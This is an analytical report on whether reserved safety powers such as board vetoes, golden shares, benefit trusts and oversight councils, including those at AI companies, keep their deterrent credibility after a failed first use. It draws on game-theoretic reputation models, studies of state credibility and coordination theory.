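# Whether reserved safety powers stay credible after a failed first use

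## What reserved safety powers are and how they fail

A reserved power is a formal right to block or reverse a decision in exceptional cases, held by a person or body outside daily management. The oldest examples come from constitutional monarchies. A king or governor-general who signs every bill and appoints whichever leader commands a parliamentary majority may still have the legal right to withhold assent from a law, refuse an early election or dismiss a prime minister. No British monarch has dismissed a government since 1834, but the legal right survives. Companies and governments have written similar rights into charters, share classes and trust deeds, usually to protect something that owners and managers might give up for money, such as a newspaper's editorial independence or the safety of an AI system.

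The holder of such a power is its guardian. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the word narrowly, for self-appointed people who may override a company's investors for the sake of its mission. Because this report compares different institutions, it also uses the word for a board, trust, council, minister or head of state. A guardian exercises the power by using it openly or by explicitly announcing that it will.

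A reserved power has much of its effect without being used. Managers who expect a plan to be vetoed, and expect the veto to hold, drop the plan or never draw it up. The conduct that the power prevents in this way is its deterrent value. Both expectations matter, because a manager has little to fear from a guardian who will never act or who will act and lose.

Deterrent value is hard to observe because it consists of things that did not happen. Fried and Reiter give a small example from the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2008 its chief executive, appointed by the parent company, Unilever, proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. Ben & Jerry's independent board objected that the closure would go against the company's social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. The public did not see the board use any power. But this account comes from the board itself, in a later lawsuit against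 Unilever, and may overstate the board's influence.

The effect of a power is easier to measure when the power is removed. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* (2026), a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, cites a 2005 study by the consultancy Oxera of British water and electricity companies. Special government shares had capped voting in these companies at 15 per cent. Within two years of those shares expiring, buyers had acquired eleven of the twelve regional electricity companies. The cap applied automatically, so the figure probably overstates what a veto would deter if a minister could choose not to use it. Still, a power that looked idle had been holding back a good deal of demand for takeovers.

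### Four families of reserved power

Board vetoes and dismissal rights come from the company's own constitution. Any board can dismiss a chief executive, but the right becomes a reserved power when directors hold it to serve a mission and do not answer to investors. The structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025 includes several such rights. A nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit it.

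A golden share is a single or special share, usually held by a government, that carries a veto over specified corporate decisions. Golden shares spread in the 1980s and 1990s, when Britain and then other European states sold off utilities, telephone companies and defence firms but wanted the final say over who could buy them. The United States acquired its first in 2025, in U.S. Steel. According to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, that share lets the government stop the company from moving its headquarters, transferring jobs abroad, and closing or idling existing plants, among other things.

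A benefit trust holds shares or rights to protect a company's stated mission and has no financial stake of its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its trust in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public. Financially disinterested trustees hold a special class of stock that has no economic rights but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

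Oversight councils are panels of outsiders who review particular decisions, such as dismissing an editor or launching a risky product. Some issue rulings that the company has promised to follow. Others only advise, and their members' main sanction is to resign in public.

The families of powers differ in how precisely a guardian can intervene. A golden share with a list of vetoes lets a minister stop one plant closure and leave everything else alone. A trust that can only elect directors has to act through them. A board whose only strong power is to dismiss the chief executive cannot use it against a single bad decision without putting the whole company at risk.

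### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their account, a superior can always reverse a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly similar things, because reversing a decision without that knowledge may lead to a worse outcome.

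A toy maker's charter might let an outside trustee reject any new toy and substitute another design. The trustee reads files a few days a month and learns enough to judge one proposal in five. The managers work with the designs every day and know enough to judge nine in ten. If neither side knows enough, the company launches nothing. The trustee then decides 20 per cent of cases on her own judgement. In another 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), she knows too little, the managers know enough, and she approves what they propose. The managers therefore have most of the real authority, even though she has all of the formal authority.

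She is not being lazy. Aghion and Tirole write the superior's expected payoff as

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is the value to her of her favourite project, E is the chance that she is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, α is the fraction of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite project, and g(E) is the cost of her inquiries. If α is 0.7, the trustee expects 0.2B + 0.504B, or about 0.70B, before subtracting that cost. If she rejected everything she could not check, she would expect 0.2B. The result depends on α being positive. A trustee who thought that the managers' favourite projects did more harm than good on average would refuse to approve projects she could not check.

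Reserved powers often come into play later than this, when a project is already under way and stopping it is expensive. Aghion and Tirole model this situation as "contingent delegation". The subordinate goes ahead without prior approval, and the superior can stop the project afterwards at a cost c, which she does only when letting it run would cost her more than c. This closely describes a power reserved for exceptional cases. If engineers threaten to leave or lenders threaten to pull out whenever the trustee steps in, c rises and the trustee will intervene in fewer cases. Reserved powers are meant for emergencies, but urgency weakens them further because a superior with little time to investigate is more likely to rubber-stamp the project.

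A count of vetoes does not show who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that any such count must be corrected for self-censorship, since subordinates stop proposing what they know will be rejected. A trustee who has vetoed nothing in ten years may therefore have a great deal of real authority or almost none.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a superior's reversal of a subordinate's decision always stands, and subordinates need no right to quit because her choices never leave them worse off than quitting would. Aghion and Tirole note that the right to quit becomes relevant once her preferred project can seriously hurt the subordinate. They also quote the economist Herbert Simon, who held that a boss has authority only within the range of actions the worker accepts. Exercises of a reserved power tend to fail at the limit of that range, where the people who would have to carry out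 an order, or pay for it, can refuse together.

### Four ways a use can fail

The use of a reserved safety power has failed if the blocked party still gets substantially what it wanted. Suppose the trustee finally vetoes a profitable toy because she believes its magnets come loose and children will swallow them.

In a *reversal*, the guardian withdraws her own veto under pressure, although nobody has overruled her or taken away her power. For example, the design team threatens to resign, retailers cancel orders, and she withdraws the veto within a week.

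The managers may instead leave the veto standing and license the design to a sister company that the charter does not mention. This is a *bypass*, in which they reach the forbidden result by a route the power does not cover. Belgium's ministers did something similar in 1990, when King Baudouin refused on grounds of conscience to sign a law liberalising abortion. They declared him unable to reign, at his own request, and signed the law in his place. Parliament restored his powers the next day.

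*Legal defeat* occurs when a court or a higher rule annuls the veto, perhaps because the trustee overstepped the charter or because the law does not allow such vetoes at all. European governments have often met the second problem. ECGI reports that the European Court of Justice ruled on golden shares 18 times between 2000 and 2013, and that only two arrangements survived. In the Volkswagen litigation, the Court held that even unused rights restrict the movement of capital, so a guardian can lose this way without having used its rights. The loss may also be partial. After the Court's 2007 ruling, Germany dropped a right of appointment and a voting cap from its Volkswagen law but kept the 20 per cent minority stake that can block decisions.

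Finally, the shareholders may abolish the veto or the trustee's post. This is *removal*, and some founding documents provide for it in advance through an override clause, which lets others, usually a supermajority of shareholders, cancel the guardian's power or dismiss the guardian. Anthropic calls its version a "failsafe"; Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An override clause can act as a deterrent even if it is never used, because a guardian who expects to be removed may never risk using the power.

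Actual failures usually combine these types. The trustee may withdraw her veto because the shareholders have called a meeting to abolish her post, and she may lose the post anyway.

### What a failure can destroy

After a reserved power fails in use, the legal right may be gone, the people who held it may be gone, or others may no longer believe that it will hold. Any of these losses can happen without the others. In the 1890s, two successive governors of New Zealand refused to appoint the new upper house members that the premier, John Ballance, wanted, until the Colonial Office in London sided with him. The governor's legal powers did not change, but later governors and ministers assumed that there would be far fewer occasions to use them.

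A government can also keep the protection after giving up the right. According to ECGI's summary of research by the political scientist Benjamin Werner, most governments gave up their golden shares after losing in court, but did so readily only where they had another instrument for the same purpose. France abolished its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine and relied instead on its rules for screening foreign investment.

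Deterrent value depends most directly on belief. Suppose the toy maker's managers would gain $1 million from a doubtful product, but lose $1 million if the trustee stopped it after they had paid for the moulds. They will hold back if they think the chance of a veto that holds is above one half. At first they think she would veto with probability 0.8 and that a veto would hold with probability 0.9, so the combined probability is 0.72 and they shelve the product. Then she loses the fight over the magnets. If they now give a veto only an even chance of holding, the combined probability drops to 0.4 and they go ahead, even though the charter has not changed.

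A legislature or a shareholders' meeting can restore a right, and whoever appoints guardians can fill a vacancy, but no vote can restore belief in a guardian. How a guardian might earn that belief again is a question for models of reputation. Replacing guardians complicates this. If observers blame the defeat on the individuals who left, the successors start fresh, but if they blame the office itself, the successors inherit the damage.

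Some uses of a reserved power, though, deserve to fail. In a failure of strength, the guardian has a good reason to act and stays within the power's purpose, but loses because the other side can do more damage. In a failure of judgement, the guardian has misread the facts, gone beyond that purpose or chosen a remedy that makes things worse, and the resistance corrects a mistake. For example, if the magnets were safe all along, the designers harmed no child by forcing the trustee to back down.

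Fried and Reiter respond to what they call the standard critique, that guardians under commercial pressure will do too little. They argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account, and can end up both hurting investors and bringing about the opposite of what they intended. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.) The worry is fair, but the outcome alone cannot show which kind of failure occurred, because a guardian with an excellent reason to act and too few allies also ends up with the opposite of what she wanted.

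Whether a failed veto was sound or foolish affects how much the power still deters managers. Managers who see a sound veto fail learn that resistance works even against a good case. If they see a foolish one fail, they may conclude only that foolish vetoes fail, and still fear the guardian when she would plainly be right. This assumes that they agree on which kind of veto they saw, which is doubtful, because those who resisted have good reason to say that the guardian's case was bad.

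Can the right, the people and the belief in the power be recovered after a failed first use, or are some of them lost permanently? The relevant cases are the boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the government golden shares in Britoil, Portugal Telecom and U.S. Steel, the heads of state of Denmark, Canada, Australia and Luxembourg, and the oversight councils at Dow Jones, Axon and Meta. Anthropic's trust is also relevant, though it has yet to face an open conflict.

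## Can one failure end a reputation? Models and evidence

Economists used an example about competing shops to work out how threats gain and lose credibility. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain with branches in several towns, where a local rival in each town in turn decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both money. A price war never pays in a single town, but it seems to pay if later rivals see it and stay away. A guardian faces much the same choice when she contests one decision partly to influence later ones.

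Selten's argument starts with the last town and works backwards. There the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival opens a shop. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore achieve nothing, since the last rival will open regardless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all the rivals open and the chain never fights. Selten did not think people would behave like this. In an earlier version of the paper, Selten (1974) wrote of a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory and plausible behaviour, and suggested that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

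The paradox implies that if everyone knew for certain that a trustee would rather give in than face a walkout, her reserved power would have no deterrent value from its first day, and no show of toughness could give it any.

### Why a little doubt is enough

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's game except that rivals no longer know exactly what the chain prefers. With a small probability p, the chain is firm, meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing a market. Otherwise it is weak and would rather share. A rival gains b if the chain shares the market and loses 1 − b if the chain fights, where b lies between 0 and 1. A weak chain earns a (more than 1) whenever a rival stays out, earns nothing when it shares, and loses 1 in a price war.

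A weak chain now has a reason to fight. If it shares a market even once, rivals learn that it is weak, and all the later ones open shops. So it imitates a firm chain while many towns remain, and rivals who expect this stay out. When n rivals are left, including the one now deciding, that rival stays out if p is greater than bⁿ. If b is one half and ten rivals are left, bⁿ is 1/1024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is firm is enough to keep that rival out.

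Deterrence weakens when few rivals remain. Suppose p is 0.1 and b is still one half. Every rival stays out until three are left. At that point bⁿ is 0.125, which exceeds p, so the next rival opens. A weak chain then fights with probability one third. If the chain fights, the remaining rivals raise their estimate that it is firm from 0.1 to 0.25, since a firm chain was certain to fight and a weak one was not. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) similarly concluded in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that fighting early rivals can be rational, even at a loss, because it keeps others away.

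So a guardian can deter challengers without a record of successful vetoes, or even a taste for conflict, as long as they cannot rule out that she would fight. This is a reasonable explanation of how a power that has never been used can still deter.

By the same logic, a chain loses its reputation for firmness the first time it gives in. A firm chain always fights, so a chain that has once shared a market must be weak, and rivals are "unshakeable in this conviction once it is formed". If the chain later starts a price war, it does not change their minds. Kreps and Wilson admit that they had some freedom in choosing what rivals believe at that point. The model would still hold if a late fight made rivals slightly less certain that the chain was weak, but a weak chain that had already given in would be no better off.

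Deterrence also requires the chain to care enough about later towns. Kreps and Wilson show that a weak chain gives in to the first rival if the next round counts for less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one. If a guardian values an undisturbed period at twice the cost of a fight, a is 2 and the limit is one third. If she discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, she falls below that limit when challenges come eleven or more years apart. This kind of reputation may therefore do little to support powers that are kept for rare emergencies or held by trustees near the end of their terms.

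How public the failure is also matters. Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a chain store may deter rivals even if they all know it is weak, as long as they are unsure whether the others know. A trustee who drops a veto in a private conversation with the chief executive reveals her weakness to one person. If newspapers report it, every manager knows, and knows that the others know.

Challengers may also have reputations to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the chain repeatedly faces one rival, and neither is sure how tough the other is. Both may keep fighting at a loss, each with only a small probability of giving in each round, because the first to give in also loses every later round. The toy maker's managers and trustee could easily spend months fighting over a minor product for this reason.

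These models fit reserved powers badly in one respect. In them, a chain loses its reputation by declining to fight. If it does fight, its staff change the prices as instructed and the price war always hurts the rival. A guardian can be fully willing to use her veto and still lose, so challengers need to estimate whether the veto would hold.

### A worked example

Challengers in this model have the same even stakes as the toy maker's managers, so they hold back if they think the chance of being stopped is above 0.5. Guardians now come in two types. Both contest every challenge, but a firm guardian succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a weak one only 20 per cent, perhaps because she has fewer allies. Nobody can see which type a guardian is, and challengers initially believe there is a 0.6 chance that she is firm. They therefore put the chance of being stopped at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56,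 and hold back.

Now something leads her to use the power anyway, and she fails. Out of 100 such guardians, 60 would be firm, and 12 of those would fail. The other 40 would be weak, and 32 of those would fail. Only 12 of the 44 who fail are firm, so the belief that she is firm falls to 0.27. A challenger's chance of being stopped falls to 0.36, so challengers go ahead.

| What challengers have seen | Belief that she is firm | Chance of being stopped | Do they hold back? |
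|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.56 | Yes |
| One failure | 0.27 | 0.36 | No |
| Two failures | 0.09 | 0.25 | No |
| One failure and one success, in either order | 0.60 | 0.56 | Yes |
| One success | 0.86 | 0.71 | Yes |

One success cancels one failure, because a firm guardian is four times as likely as a weak one to succeed and a quarter as likely to fail. A failure therefore does more harm on the first use than on a second use that follows a success. If a guardian wins once and then loses, challengers again think she is firm with probability 0.6, and she deters them as well as she did at the start. A guardian could also still deter challengers after a failed first use if they initially put that probability above 0.8.

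The failure does not embolden every challenger either. A challenger that gains 1 by winning but loses 3 if stopped holds back whenever the chance of being stopped is above 0.25, so it still holds back at 0.36. After one failure, the guardian may no longer deter an experiment that risks little, but it may still deter a project that would bring ruinous losses if abandoned.

The damage is permanent only under the assumption that firm guardians never fail. A single failure then proves that the guardian is weak, and the probability that she is firm falls to zero. Later successes cannot raise it, because Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability from evidence) multiplies the old probability, and any multiple of zero is zero. If firm guardians sometimes fail, the probability can become very small but never reaches zero, and later successes can restore it.

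### Recovery when guardians change

Even a belief of zero can recover if the guardian might be a different person next year. Suppose that in each period there is a 20 per cent chance that a new guardian takes over, that new guardians are firm with probability 0.6, and that challengers do not notice the change. With no further contests, the belief follows a simple rule:

next belief = 0.8 × present belief + 0.2 × 0.6

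It rises from 0.27 to 0.34, 0.39, 0.43, 0.47, 0.49 and then 0.51, and deterrence returns after six periods. If a period is a year, guardians serve five years on average, and the power is of little use against this kind of challenger for about one full term.

If the belief has fallen to zero, recovery takes nine periods when firm guardians always succeed and weak ones never do. If weak guardians instead succeed a fifth of the time, challengers will hold back at a belief of only 0.375, and deterrence returns after five periods. This is sooner than in the noisy case, even though the belief fell further, because a firm guardian who always succeeds deters challengers more than one who sometimes fails.

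*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) builds a full model of this idea. Households decide whether to produce goods, and a government then either taxes them at a known rate or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always taxes, while an opportunistic one may do either. If a government's type is fixed, one confiscation destroys trust for good and households stop producing. But if its type can change without households seeing it, trust comes back, even if a change is very unlikely in any one period.

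It comes back gradually. For some time after a betrayal, an opportunistic government behaves well in some periods and betrays in others, unpredictably. Each period of good behaviour raises households' belief that they face the trustworthy type. Phelan's formula for the belief in the next period, while trust is still low, is

μ(1 − ε − δ)/μ* + ε

where μ is the present belief, μ* is the belief at which trust returns, ε is the chance that a bad government gives way to a good one, and δ is the chance of the opposite change. The replacement rates in the worked example give an ε of 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6) and a δ of 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4). With μ* at 0.5, the belief starts at 0.12 in the period after a betrayal, rises to 0.31 after one period of good conduct and reaches 0.62 after two. Replacement alone took nine periods to repair a belief that had fallen to zero. Replacement together with visible good conduct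 takes three.

In Phelan's model, rebuilt trust remains at risk because a government that is still opportunistic when trust returns betrays it at the first opportunity. Governments that have recently betrayed trust are also more likely to do so again than those that have not, so households are right to be slow to forgive.

Replacing the guardians helps only if the new ones are likely enough to be firm. If that probability is 0.4, challengers' belief that the guardians are firm drifts towards 0.4, the chance of being stopped never rises above 0.44, and challengers never resume holding back. This is a danger after a failed exercise, because the winning side may help choose the successors. Most of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 left the board within days, and observers could reasonably ask whether their successors came from the same pool. But a visible replacement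 from a pool that challengers respect could restore the belief to 0.6 at once.

Reputations can also fade without a single major defeat. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved that a player whose conduct others observe only through noisy results cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be credible if everyone knew the player's type. When observers are nearly sure that a guardian is firm, they attribute an occasional lapse to bad luck. A weak guardian therefore loses little reputation with each lapse and lapses more often, and over a long enough record observers can tell that she is weak. Phelan concludes from this work that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing doubt about types, such as a change of government.

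The long run may be very long for a reserved power, since a guardian who acts once in ten years leaves a short record. But the result does change what a failed exercise should be compared with, because a reputation that rests on bluff would eventually have worn out anyway, and the failure makes this happen sooner.

### The trap

In the worked example, one success after the failure would have repaired all the damage. But the guardian has to act to succeed, and she now has less reason to act. Suppose she gains V from a successful veto and loses L, perhaps her post, from a failed one. She may be no surer than her challengers whether she is firm, since much of her strength depends on what other people do. Before the failure, with a 56 per cent chance of success, acting was worthwhile if V was more than about 0.8 times L. With a 36 per cent chance, V must be at least 1.75 times L. She will therefore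 let through bad decisions that she would once have fought, and pass up most of her chances to show that she can win.

Inaction after a failed first use can further damage a guardian's reputation. Suppose that, after the failure, a firm guardian would contest 70 per cent of objectionable projects and a weak one 30 per cent. If she then lets a bad project through uncontested, challengers lower their belief that she is firm from 0.27 to 0.14, because a weak guardian is more likely to stay silent. This happens even though she has not lost a second time.

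Phelan's governments escape this trap because they set a tax rate every period, even when almost nobody produces anything, so households always have some conduct to observe. A reserved power produces no such regular evidence. *Institutional Fragility, Breakdown of Trust*, Velasco and Funk's model of social unrest in Chile, describes a similar circle in which effectiveness helps to create trust in government and trust makes government more effective, so trust can disappear overnight.

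After a failure, deterrence returns once the guardian has as many successes as failures. A firm guardian who contests every challenge will eventually reach that point, on average in fewer than two further contests, while a weak one who does the same has only a one-in-four chance of reaching it. Since challengers think there is a 27 per cent chance that she is firm, they should put the overall chance of a recovery at about 45 per cent. These figures assume that she keeps her post and her legal powers throughout, but a failed exercise puts both in doubt.

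### Do states lose credibility by backing down?

Companies have produced too few contested vetoes to test such models, but states have threatened one another and backed down for centuries. In the classic view, argued by the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling, a United States failure to respond to a Soviet probe in one place would invite bolder ones elsewhere. American leaders often reasoned this way. When North Korea attacked the South in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake.

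The political scientist Jonathan Mercer thought Acheson had misjudged the audience. According to an account of Mercer's work in The New Republic, French leaders worried more that American resolve would start a major war over territory of little strategic value. In *Reputation and international politics* (1996), Mercer examined a series of crises before the First World War and argued that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Leaders welcome an adversary's retreat, so they attribute it to the situation and do not expect the adversary to retreat next time. On this view, a state can gain a reputation for toughness among its enemies, but hardly ever one for weakness.

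In *What causes credibility?*, Press (2001) argues that a state's past conduct barely affects whether others believe its threats. He used American and British archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, when the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. Western leaders took each new threat more seriously, though they should have taken it less seriously if broken threats destroy credibility. Press attributes this to the growth of Soviet power. The same leaders worried constantly about their own reputations while paying no attention to the Soviet record.

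Britain and France gave way to Germany several times in the 1930s. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) finds that German leaders still believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. On this account, a threat is credible when a state has the means to carry it out and enough at stake to want to.

One of two objections in *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) is that interests and past conduct are not rival explanations. Nobody can directly observe how much a government cares about an island or a border, so others estimate it partly from what the government did before. A leader who says "they don't care enough to fight" may be relying on that past conduct without mentioning it.

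They also object that Mercer and Press looked for the effects of reputation in the wrong place, in what leaders discuss during a crisis. Leaders then discuss new information, such as troop movements and the latest messages, because they already used the old information in deciding whether to start the crisis. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. Someone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct trace of that reasoning. The effects of reputation should therefore appear mainly in how often other states start disputes.

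To test this, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to open fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. Each rating counted fully in the following year, then lost a tenth of its original value each year until it reached zero. They also accounted for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and the number of disputes the target had recently been in.

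A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Without adjusting for how many disputes the target got into, the figure was more than two and a half times, so some of the raw effect came from certain countries being quarrelsome. The result also held in a second data set, on international crises, and when each pair of countries was compared only with itself over time.

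The effect was weaker among onlookers. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the country to which the target had yielded, the increase in risk fell from over 100 per cent to about 60 per cent. The effect was far stronger when the same issue was at stake. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had no statistically significant effect on that risk. Winning helped, but by less. A country without a recent victory was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

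These are large effects on a small risk, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo built the ten-year decline into their measure and tried other rates as a check, so it is not a finding that reputations take ten years to heal. Countries also did not yield at random, so some may have yielded because of a weakness that the controls missed but later challengers could see.

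The study also leaves out the countries most relevant to a defeated guardian, those that fought and lost. Such a country looks weak but also willing to fight. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield but gained politically from having dared to start it. Because of this ambiguity, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave these countries neither a good nor a bad mark. They cite work by the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who found that states that had failed to use force faced more challenges from the same opponent, while states that had been defeated faced fewer. The statistics on yielding are therefore most relevant to a guardian who withdraws her own veto, and much less relevant to one who insists on it until a court or a shareholders' meeting overrules her.

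Not everyone accepts that the study measures reputation at all. *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, a blog post by a researcher who studies American threats, calls its findings invalid for that reason. Some of this is a quarrel about words. In a longer reply on the website War on the Rocks, the same critic agrees that a state's record of past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, and objects mainly to the idea that the United States must intervene in one country in order to coerce another. For deterrent value, the influence of the record is what counts, whatever one calls it. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, see the field moving towards agreement that reputation matters, with more to learn about when observers draw on it and how. (Yarhi-Milo is of course a party to the dispute.)

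Observers can draw different conclusions from the same failure. In *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, Myrick and Marble (2026) compared 17,258 survey answers from 24 countries, given in the month before and the month after Kabul fell to the Taliban in August 2021. Approval of American leadership dropped by 4 to 5 percentage points, though approval doesn't measure whether people believe a threat. Myrick and Marble also describe experiments by Kim, Byun and Ko in South Korea, in which people reminded of the withdrawal from Afghanistan had more confidence in American protection once they recognised that leaving might free resources for East Asia.

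Two studies of leadership change bear on the model of replacement. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's bad record had about the same effect whether or not the leader who had yielded was still in power. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) reports two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and the other about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. The experiments varied whether a country had stood firm or backed down before, and whether the same leader was still in charge. Respondents expected past behaviour to continue even under a new leader, but expected it more strongly under the old one. The leader's part of the reputation was about half the size of the country's, which implies that a new leader would remove roughly a third of the total.

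That share was larger when the leader had more influence over policy. The respondents were members of the public, and real adversaries may judge differently, but the logic is sensible. People can infer a good deal about what will happen next from the departure of a dominant trustee who made a bad decision, but less from the replacement of a committee's members if the rules they decided under remain in place.

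### What carries over to companies

States and guardians differ most in where their strength comes from. A state that decides to fight has its own army, while a trustee who vetoes a product has only a document and depends on staff, investors and business partners to go along with it. When her veto fails, challengers learn something about her, but they may learn more about those other people, whose incentives can change quickly.

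This makes Press's argument stronger within a company than between states. In the earlier example, the guardian's failed first exercise left challengers believing there was a 0.27 chance that she was firm. If, a year later, a dangerous product has frightened the retailers and the engineers who threatened to resign have found that nobody is hiring, a firm guardian might succeed 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 40 per cent. The chance of being stopped would then be 0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.4, or about 0.54. Challengers would hold back again, even though nobody had revised their opinion of her and she had not won anything. By the same arithmetic, a guardian with an excellent record can stop deterring challengers when her allies leave.

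But a general staff can count an opponent's divisions, while managers can only guess how many colleagues would resign over a veto, and the colleagues themselves may not know until it happens. Past contests are more informative when present strength is this hard to see. A guardian's first use of its power is often the only one on record, so a manager has little other evidence for predicting the outcome of a second. I expect the record to matter more in a boardroom than Press found it did in Berlin or Cuba, at least until something visibly changes the balance of support.

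The findings on repeated opponents and similar issues probably also apply to guardians, though the exact numbers do not. The managers who beat a guardian are usually still there to make the next proposal, so they are in the position of a state that has won a concession rather than an onlooker. Civil conflict is a closer parallel than war between states, because one government faces many possible challengers within one country. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, an article for War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. A trustee who gives way on one product launch should expect the next test to be another launch, but may keep more of her power over a sale of the company.

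Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked for damage to reputation before open conflict started, and the same approach makes sense here. During a dispute, managers will talk about lawyers, money and who is threatening to leave. The effect of an earlier failure is more likely to appear in the plans they drew up beforehand, including some they would once have dropped without showing anyone.

Guardians also differ from states because they can lose the power itself after a defeat. A government that backs down over a border still has the right to defend it the following year. But if a trustee loses, the shareholders may rewrite the charter to take away her power, and her reputation for firmness would no longer matter.

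## Why staff, investors and partners decide whether an order holds

A trustee may keep her post and legal powers and still find that nobody carries out her orders. Suppose the toy maker's trustee can also dismiss the chief executive, and does so. The dismissal works only if the finance director takes instructions from the successor, the designers keep coming to work, the bank keeps lending and the shops keep ordering. These people can defeat her without breaking the law if they stop cooperating, and each will decide whether to do so partly by guessing what the others will do.

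Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model this dependence for a political ruler, whose decisions have no effect unless soldiers, police and officials carry them out. Officials choose how hard to work on an illegal order, knowing they may be punished if the ruler later loses power. The ruler is more likely to keep power if they all work hard, so each official has more reason to work hard if he expects the others to. Officials may therefore put great effort or very little into the same order, depending only on what they expect of one another.

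A guardian's lawful order can run into the same problem. A personnel manager who helps install a new chief executive may lose her job if the old one returns next week. If she thinks he is likely to return, she will stall, and if her colleagues also stall, his return becomes more likely.

### Focal points and limits that enforce themselves

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked an admittedly unscientific sample, mostly around New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a choice that stands out enough for each person to expect the others to expect it. People often accepted a focal point even when it favoured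 someone else, because they knew the other side would count on it.

Who runs a company is a question of this kind. The focal answer is usually whoever has the legal right, and a manager who dislikes a veto obeys it because he expects everyone else to. A popular founder can become a rival focal point. Schelling also noted that members of a mob are safe only if they act together, and that an "incident" can take the place of a leader by showing everyone when to act. A sudden dismissal can be such an incident for a workforce. An open letter with a running count of signatures works better because each employee can see how many others have signed.

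Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect a limit on their power only if doing so is in their own interest, which it may not be if citizens cannot act together against a breach. Acting together is hard without some common guide because citizens' situations differ. On this view, as Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe it in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, constitutions are self-enforcing pacts among different groups.

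The toy maker's charter could work in the same way. Executives will respect a rule against selling a toy over the trustee's objection if they expect the staff to refuse to ship the toy, and each employee will find it easier to refuse if the others do. A precise rule makes it easier for staff to act together, because everyone can tell whether a toy has left the warehouse without the trustee's signature, but they could argue for months about whether selling it violated the company's values.

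Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler held penalties and legitimacy constant in a property dispute and found that a legal rule affected compliance only when the situation involved coordination. A clear charter may therefore sway employees who mainly want to side with their colleagues, but it may do little to restrain an executive who would gain from a breach whatever anyone else did.

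### A model of revolt

Economic models called global games address how much support a guardian needs, which focal points do not show. In these models, people with slightly different information must decide whether to act together.

In the version used here, each employee chooses whether to join a revolt. Those who join lose c, a number between 0 and 1, whether or not the revolt succeeds, and gain 1 if it does. Joining therefore yields 1 − c if the revolt succeeds and −c if it fails, while staying at work yields 0. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than c.

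The revolt succeeds if the share of staff who join is at least θ, the guardian's strength, which is roughly the share of staff she can lose without falling. A guardian with a strength of 0.5 falls if half the staff leave. One with a strength above 1 would survive even if everyone left, perhaps because the company could hire replacements.

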